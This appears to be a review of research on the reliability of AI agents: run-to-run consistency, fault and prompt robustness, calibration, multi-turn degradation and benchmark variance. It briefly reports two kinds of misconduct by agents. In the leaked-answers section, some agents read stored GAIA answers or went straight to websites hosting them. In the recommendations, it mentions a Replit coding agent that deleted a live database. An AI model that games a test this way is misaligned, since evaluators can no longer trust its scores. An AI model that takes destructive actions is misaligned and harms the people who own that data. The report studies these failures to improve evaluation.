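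Agents repeated their choice of actions more consistently than the order of those actions, which the team calls a "what but not when" pattern. Some of that gap comes from the formulas, because runs that use different actions also differ in sequence. Resource use also varied between runs. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean, and its score of 0.84 on τ-bench to about 17% of the mean.

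The team also compared GAIA's three levels of difficulty. For most models, outcome consistency either rose or fell steadily as questions got harder. It had seemed plausible that consistency would be lowest on medium questions, since agents might reliably succeed on easy ones and reliably fail on hard ones. Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on harder questions, and most models' costs became less predictable.

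The models differ very little in consistency on τ-bench. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. The figures are 60.3% and 0.795 in the university's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and 20.5% and 0.761 in its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These numbers fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although Rabanser and colleagues describe five. For instance, 62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5%, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, and a difference of one task is too small to rank models by.

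### Faults, rewording and confidence

Nearly all the agents handled injected faults well. On GAIA, every model except GPT-5.2 kept at least 95% of its normal accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 in overall reliability on GAIA (0.79 to 0.72), mostly because it handled faults better.

The test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, although they describe the agent as doing this. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, and the agent would face a lasting fault on only about 2% of its calls. The team concedes that its faults and format changes cover only some of what agents meet in use, since deployed agents also face database migrations and new tool versions.

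Rewording the prompts hurt performance more. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, although the newest models did fairly well. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. The team attributes this to the tasks themselves, because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a completely different web search. If that is right, robustness in a refund agent with a dozen tools does not guarantee robustness in an agent with a browser.

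Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most clearly in Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench, though the newer Claude models improved modestly.

Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, did not improve consistently in newer models. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (0.72 versus 0.57) but slightly lower on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest GAIA accuracy of all 15 models, but its discrimination is 0.57, well below that of the two older Gemini models in the table. Its confidence ratings indicate fairly well how often it is right, but they barely help identify which answers are wrong.

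### Fewer violations, but not much milder

GPT-4o found violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's attempts at the τ-bench tasks and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Across all the models, the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. However, GPT-5.5's violations had an average weight of 0.60, which is slightly worse than "medium" and nearly as serious as Claude 3 Haiku's 0.70. GPT-5.5's average is very uncertain because it is based on so few violations, and it depends on the judgment of GPT-4o, an older and weaker model.

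### How well the study holds up

The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and a harness can matter as much as a model. The same Princeton team has tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model scored 33% with the team's own general-purpose harness, which the team also used for GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Code* page. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the team announced on Princeton University's *HAL* site that it considered the benchmark solved. These scores measure accuracy and don't measure how consistency would change with the harness, but they make it risky to treat the reliability scores as properties of the models alone. The team plans to repeat the study with Claude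 Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The temperature setting also complicates comparisons between models. Most of the older models ran at zero, while the reasoning models kept the randomness their providers had chosen. This could make the reasoning models look less consistent than they would under equal conditions. The team mentions a different problem: people who want the highest accuracy may need a temperature above zero, and agents would then be less consistent in use than in the tests.

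The overall reliability score depends on subjective choices, such as weighting its components equally. Equal weights give robustness a third of the score, and even Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.92 on robustness, so differences between models look small. From Claude 3 Haiku to the highest-ranked model on the dashboard, overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which is 58% of the gain needed for a perfect score. Accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% between the same two models, which is 70% of the gain needed. By this measure, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than it appears to in the team's graphs.

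Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this kind of objection in *New Paper*, an essay on the February version. They chose the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. They also point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. The study doesn't test that expectation. They also respond to the objection that accurate enough agents need no separate measure of reliability. For high-stakes autonomous work, they accept this only at accuracies of 99.9% or more.

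The metrics are not fully independent of accuracy either, although the team designed them to be. An agent that always claims complete confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability rises whenever it gets more tasks right, even if it is no better at judging when it will fail. This supports the team's conclusion, since some of the small measured gain in reliability may just reflect higher accuracy.

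#### The corrected formula

According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, the February version measured outcome consistency by comparing the variance of a task's runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate. The team had used the formula for estimating variance from a sample, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 whenever the outcomes differed. The score was then 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the software raised it to 0. Tasks with three and four successes in five runs therefore both scored 0.

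The old metric was effectively the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting scored 0.54 on τ-bench because its runs agreed on 14 of 26 tasks. The corrected formula would put the same results between 0.56 and 0.70. Four outside readers spotted the mistake. The February essay's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency is out of date, and the averages on the dashboard now run from 0.55 to 0.87. The correction raises agents' consistency scores, but their runs still disagree.

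#### Leaked and faulty answers

While preparing the revision, the team found that agents could access the GAIA answers. The correct answer was stored in a folder the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The team closed all three routes. It also added a missing software component, whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A bug like that lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because an agent that cannot open a file fails every time.

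Wrong answer keys in the faulty τ-bench tasks distorted the scores. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned tasks. An agent that correctly and confidently refused therefore counted as both wrong and overconfident. With the faulty tasks included, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) had an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. Without them, its accuracy was 67.7% and its calibration score 0.81, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent once the team dropped the faulty tasks. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys do not fully explain the low consistency scores.

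#### Reviewers' objections

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, strongly recommended accepting the 14-model version but doubted that equal weights suit everyone, since a bank cares far more about violations than about variable running costs. The reviewer also questioned relying on agents' own confidence ratings and on an AI judge, and asked whether some metrics overlap, which would count one property twice in the total. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are subjective and that the judge has reliability problems. They advise users to choose their own weights and to look at individual metrics before the total.

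The conference's reviewers prompted the team to consider changing the study's title to one about measuring reliability rather than defining it. The team kept the original title because other researchers were already citing the study under it, but added a comparison with the classical definition of reliability.

Another objection is that consistency can be undesirable, in trajectories as well as in creative work. An agent that tries different routes may get around an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users who value flexibility can leave trajectory consistency out of the score. They add that training for consistency could discourage the exploration through which models find new strategies. The essay suggests, as a compromise, that an agent explore during development and then follow one settled plan in use. These replies are reasonable, but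 they also limit the usefulness of a single reliability ranking, because coding agents and refund agents should be scored on different things.

### The team's recommendations

Rabanser and colleagues make four recommendations. They want benchmarks to repeat each task, vary its wording and environment, and run again at intervals to catch outdated results.

The researchers also want developers to design agents for reliability as well as accuracy. They argue that developers seem to have trained for calibration and safety, which improved noticeably, and neglected consistency and discrimination, which barely changed. The companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm this. Better calibration could also be a by-product of greater capability, and the researchers cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

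Third, Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial into regular use, and that they investigate incidents as airlines do. They do not propose particular minimum scores. The team has offered its framework to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidance on evaluating AI. They argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind several public failures, including a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database, but they made this judgment in hindsight and did not run the tests on those systems.

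Finally, the researchers want reliability requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an assistant that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably. But if an airline let the same system issue refunds unsupervised, the system's mistakes would reach customers.

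## Other experiments that repeat the same task

Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same tasks five times and found that the results often differed between runs. Other teams have repeated easier questions, longer jobs and ordinary conversations and found such differences too, though they also count other problems as unreliability.

### Easy questions

Models that can solve hard mathematical problems still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts meant to be so simple that a failure would look absurd. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others test basic arithmetic or whether a model follows a formatting rule. The prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task.

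The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. On the strictest score, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it gets every version right in all four runs. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four runs was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not consistently.

Each family has four versions, and each version was run four times, giving 16 answers per family. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independent of the others, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top five did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on certain prompts, as Agent A's do. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

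Users who ask equally easy questions should see fewer mistakes than these scores indicate, because the team filtered the prompts. Before accepting the first prompt of a family, the team ran it four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. This filter may also be a little unfair to the five models, since some prompts were included because those models failed them.

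The exam also tests single answers, not agents. Kelly and colleagues chose this so the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. An agent that misreads a picture might notice the mistake two steps later, or it might act on it.

### The same tools, with different details

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated office tasks such as finding a colleague's address and sending a message. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, using ten simulated tools for email, calendars, contacts and similar services. The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so they could not cause differences between runs.

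Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls by edit distance, as Rabanser and colleagues did, and separately compared the values the agent passed to each tool. The score for values is the number that two runs share at a given step, divided by the number of distinct values in both. If one run refunds $200 to a credit card and another refunds $250 to the same card, they share one value out of three and score 0.33.

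The order of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the details scored 0.69. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered the scores to 0.79 and 0.52. The agents' closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a developer who tests an agent by comparing its wording will see failures that don't indicate a real problem.

Yagubyan regards variation in details as harmless because it had no clear relationship with correctness. However, variation in the order of tool use was related to correctness. Where a model used its tools in a steady order on a task, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where the order varied more. Yagubyan therefore suggests that operators compare each run's tool calls with those of a reference run, a check that requires no answer key.

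Part of that relationship comes from the grading, which checks whether the agent called all the required tools. An agent that sometimes skips one loses marks for both consistency and correctness. The conclusion about details also may not apply to other work, since the amount of a refund would count as a detail.

Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls, where 60% of the differences between runs first appeared. But most of these tasks need only two or three calls, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. Agents in the Princeton study scored much lower for the order of actions on GAIA, probably because its questions allow longer and more varied searches. The models Yagubyan tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old by now, and all ran at a temperature of 1.0.

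### Why one benchmark score is not enough

Developers often report a coding agent's score from a single attempt at each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much these scores vary by chance. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes automated tests. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

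The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If an old version scores 31% and a new one scores 33%, each with one attempt per task, the two versions may be equally good.

Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the gap, and it lowered the average score of one agent, DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Individual tasks varied much more than the totals, so a steady benchmark score is poor evidence that an agent will do the same thing twice with a particular bug. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% all five times, which leaves about 37% that it solved in some runs but not others. Devstral 2, a stronger model, had mixed results on about 27% of tasks with the simpler harness. No combination's total moved by more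 than six points, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out over 500 tasks.

Two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically diverged early, by the fifth token at a temperature of 1.0 and by the 56th at zero. In one example, another model, Qwen3-32B, was asked to change how a web framework splits lists into pages. Two runs at zero temperature had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, after which one planned to "search for" the relevant code and the other planned to "check" it. The first run searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. One pair of runs cannot prove that the choice of verb made the difference, but it shows that runs can end differently after differing only slightly at the start.

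### Longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. The tasks are divided equally between four bands of length and three kinds of work (programming, web research and document processing). Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

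In the standard harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% as tasks got longer, and was 52.1% on the longest. The decline depended on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a weak guide to how much work an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length takes 15 to 25.

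Scores on short tasks did not reliably predict scores on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on the longest tasks Llama scored 54.5% and Qwen3 scored 34.3%.

These results mostly show that long tasks are harder, though Khanal and colleagues present them as a decline in reliability. They define their "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, which would use the repeated runs, but then plot pass@1.

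Their "variance amplification factor" has a similar problem. It divides the variance of success rates on long tasks by the variance on short ones. They interpret a high value as growing variability between runs, but they calculate the variance across tasks. If every task counted only as a success or a failure, a success rate of p would give a variance of p(1 − p). DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93.3% of the tasks in the two shorter bands and 83.2% in the two longer ones, which implies a factor of about 2.2. The reported factor is 2.49. For Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely succeeded at either length, the same calculation gives 0.31 and the reported factor is 0.26. The measure therefore adds little information beyond the success rates.

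The researchers also conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure, but their examples are two of the weaker models. DeepSeek V3's success fell more slowly than that. By the same method, which treats the third band as four times the length of the first, its score should have dropped from 92.9% to about 74%, but it dropped only to 84.8%.

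A further measure, intended to detect "meltdowns", flags runs in which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly. It flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and almost none by weak models, even though DeepSeek V3 was one of the best performers. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to strong models trying more ambitious strategies. The measure may also be flagging sensible use of many tools as confusion.

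### Tasks that unfold over a conversation

An airline customer rarely gives the agent everything it needs in the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user gives information bit by bit instead of all at once. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

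One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The model first learns only that he is getting ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give his rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the melting rate of two every 15 minutes. If the model answers before it receives the melting rate, it will say three hours and then have to change its answer to five.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When models received the instruction in pieces over a conversation, their average scores were 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list, so splitting the instruction does not by itself explain the drop. If anything, the conversations made it easier to score well, since a model could make several attempts and the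 simulation stopped as soon as one was right.

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of an instruction's ten scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. The team concluded that the models had usually kept the ability to do the task but had become much less dependable at it.

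These definitions attribute much of the fall in scores to unreliability. Four of the six kinds of task are marked simply right or wrong, and on those the aptitude score is 100 if at least two runs in ten succeed. Suppose a model gets an instruction right ten times out of ten in a single message and three times out of ten in conversation. Its average has fallen by 70 points, but its aptitude has not changed and its unreliability has gone from 0 to 100. With eight successes in conversation, its unreliability would also be 100, although most users would find it far more dependable than with three. The large fall in average scores does not depend on how the team divided it between aptitude and unreliability.

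The trouble seemed to come from models answering too early, filling gaps with their own assumptions, and then relying on their earlier wrong answers when new information arrived. Lowering the temperature did little to help. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was still around 30 points in conversation, compared with 2.8 with full instructions. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 for the full instruction.

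#### Later tests

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The committee that gave the original study a 2026 prize discussed the age of the models tested but judged that the conclusions still applied (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

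In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used Laban's method on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in conversation, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The team ran each conversation only once, so they could not measure how much of the loss came from bad luck on a particular run.

The same researchers tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks marked right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Because some answers would have changed on any second attempt, the team also regenerated answers without editing the history in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, and the edited versions still did clearly better.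 The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points. Replacing the replies helped with calls to outside software but hurt programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and reports that the losses shrink considerably if another model first rewrites the user's messages as a clear instruction. But misunderstanding does not seem to be the only cause. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated users who withdrew or replaced parts of their request. Eight models fully solved fewer tasks than when the final request came in one message. Correctly restating that request during the conversation helped, but the models still did worse than with a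 single message.

The problem also appears outside the original six kinds of task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. A refund agent that passes tests in which customers explain everything at once may therefore do worse with real customers.

### The same wrong answer every time

More consistent runs would not fix all of these failures. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a code change in all 250 runs, but only 44% passed the tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its submissions failed, accounting for 95 of its 139 failed runs. The same happened to Llama 4 Maverick on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four.

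For most tasks and models, either all five runs passed or none did, and the Princeton measure of outcome consistency assigns the highest score in both cases. A company that checks only whether its agent consistently finishes would miss GPT-5's 19 failures.

In one case, a Python library for astronomy silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The right fix was to remove the conversion. On all five runs, Claude instead added a warning that the behaviour would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the request in the same way but took only about seven steps.

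Mehta argues that this is typical, and that agents repeat one misreading instead of making random errors. The statistical evidence for that is weaker than the example. GPT-5's repeated wrong changes had an average textual similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for changes to different tasks. But 0.27 is far from identical, and any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same few lines, so they would resemble each other even if the mistakes differed. The results establish that agents repeatedly fail the same tasks, whether or not they make the same mistake each time. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model, and for these the bug report or the tests could be partly to blame.

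Prompting did not help much. GPT-5's success rate was 44.4% without either instruction, 46.0% when it was asked to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test first. Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. All four models still changed the code in at least 60% of runs.

Mehta's results show a limit to Yagubyan's proposal to use consistency as a warning sign. Measuring consistency can help an operator find tasks on which an agent behaves differently from run to run, but not tasks on which it is always wrong. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 also varied less than Gemini in the number of steps it took, yet it solved fewer tasks. Different kinds of consistency were only weakly correlated. An agent whose runs were similar in length did not necessarily use similar commands or produce similar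 code.

*AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs of coding agents and classed 10.7% of the successful runs as "lucky". In these runs the agent had, for example, retried blindly, undone its own progress or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. An agent that passes a task five times this way has a good record on that task, but a reviewer would have less reason to trust it with another task.

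### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs depends on what a developer wants to claim. To compare two agents on a fixed benchmark, the developer needs to know the standard deviation of the total score, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, d. Each agent then needs about 15.7 × (σ/d)² runs through the whole benchmark. With that many, a real difference of size d has an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these numbers for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment:

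| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

A leaderboard with one run per agent can therefore support a claim that one agent is ten points better than another, but not a claim that it is two points better. Even 36 runs establish a difference only on those 500 tasks, and it might not hold on others.

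Supporting a claim about a single task takes more runs than most of these experiments used. Agent B passes five runs out of five more often than not, which makes it look perfectly consistent. A tester needs 29 runs of one request for a 95% chance of seeing the agent fail at least once. Mehta recommends at least three runs per task, which is enough to improve an average but gives little information about any one task. Yagubyan found that scores from ten runs were only moderately stable and suggests at least 30. Estimating pass^k for a large k, or using the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on the rate of a rare failure, can require even more runs.

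When the number of runs is fixed, repeating each task also means testing fewer tasks. Suppose the airline can run its refund agent 1,000 times. If it tries 1,000 different requests once each, its estimate of a 90% success rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. If it tries 100 requests ten times each, the standard error is still about one point for Agent B, but it rises to three points for Agent A, because Agent A gets the same result every time it repeats a request, so the extra runs add no information about its average.

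The airline could not tell the two agents apart from one run per request, however, because each would fail about 100 of the 1,000. It could find out which kind of agent it has by running the failed requests twice more, which would take about 200 extra runs. Agent A would fail nearly all of these requests both times, while Agent B would fail only about one of them both times.

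## Experiments on foreseeing failure

Rerunning failed requests shows an airline what kind of agent it has, but only after customers have received wrong answers. To stop a wrong refund before it goes out, the airline needs a signal that flags doubtful requests. The easiest signal to try is the agent's own confidence score.

### From a confidence score to a decision

Suppose the refund agent gives a confidence score before each payment and acts alone if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, a member of staff checks the case. The right threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $25, a check pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 5/25, or 20%, so the threshold is 80% confidence. If a wrong refund costs $100, the threshold rises to 95%.

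Take two new agents, C and D, which each handle 1,000 requests and get 900 right. Agent C states 98% confidence on 800 requests, of which it gets 784 right, and 58% on the other 200, of which it gets 116 right. Agent D states 90% on everything. Both are perfectly calibrated. If staff never make mistakes, the results are:

| Policy | Cases sent to staff | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
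| Agent C, threshold 80% | 200 | 16 | $1,400 |
| Agent D, threshold 80% | 0 | 100 | $2,500 |
| Agent D, 200 cases picked at random | 200 | 80 | $3,000 |
| Agent D, threshold 95% | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |

To get Agent D's errors down to 16, the airline would have to send 840 cases to staff. At these prices, the airline would be better off not checking Agent D at all, since each $5 check saves only $2.50 on average.

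Suppose Agent C is overconfident and states 99% and 90% where it used to state 98% and 58%. A threshold of 80% no longer flags any cases. An airline with a record of past results can raise the threshold to 95% and flag the same 200 cases as before, but no threshold would help with Agent D.

With more finely graded scores, the airline could use two thresholds. The agent would pay immediately when its confidence is above both, ask a supervisor to approve the payment when it is between them, and hand the whole request to staff when it is below both.

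### Confidence before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents give scores like Agent C's. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to about four files on average. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code change. The second agent could read files but not run tests.

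| Model | Success rate | Mean confidence afterwards | Discrimination before | Discrimination afterwards | Discrimination when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, although task difficulty accounts for some of the gap. An average confidence of 77% would be too low for a refund agent that is right 90% of the time. The models' poor discrimination is more worrying. Random scores would get 0.5 for discrimination, and Agent C's scores get 0.86. If Agent C's two-level scores discriminated only as well as the best in the table, 200 checks would catch about 45 of its 100 errors instead of 84.

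Seeing the finished work did not improve the forecasts. For all three models, estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting seemed unlikely to be found without outside documentation. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible code change that turned out to fail.

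Confidence mostly fell during the work. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by which point it was too pessimistic. Confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so an operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped both kinds.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of checking correctness reduced overconfidence but roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new field and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad changes equally. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration for that model by rescaling its ordinary scores with a formula.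 Gemini and Claude lowered their scores more for failed changes than for successful ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found a related problem in agents that control a body. The eight models it covers generally expected near-complete success before they started. Their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as they worked but were still too high at the end. Their judgments of progress so far, however, got worse. Early in a task nothing is finished, so reporting no progress is usually right. Later the agent has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold. These results concern calibration, which can improve without any gain in discrimination, as the Princeton study found.

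### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know.

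In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A guessing rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the rate covers only the questions the model fails to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of all questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It must therefore be wrong on about 12% of all questions, which makes its guessing rate about 57%. Gemini 4 Argon is right on 48% of all questions and wrong on about 2%.

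Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher net score than Argon, 67 to 46, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If a wrong answer lost more than about three times as many points as a right one gains, Argon would score higher. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

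The figures also depend on the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15%. The 4% came a month later, after the firm removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The gap between different tests can be far larger. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then 2%, although Artificial Analysis had measured 51%. Figures that far apart cannot describe the same behaviour, so a buyer comparing "hallucination rates" from two sources needs to know what each one measures.

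### Does scoring teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two causes. The first is early training, when a model learns to imitate text. A model that cannot distinguish false statements from facts will produce some false ones. The second is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

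The remedy follows from the same arithmetic as the airline's threshold. If a wrong answer loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to change their scoring because they think more hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

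One objection is that better scoring would solve only part of the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that common benchmarks, including SWE-bench, give no credit for expressing doubt, but treats this as amplifying a level of error that would exist anyway. It adds that training models on human ratings creates another incentive to sound certain, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not change that preference.

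Guessing is also sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025) shares the concern that wrong answers go unpenalised, but makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt is useful even if it might fail. This exception suits programmers because they can test the result, which airline customers usually can't do.

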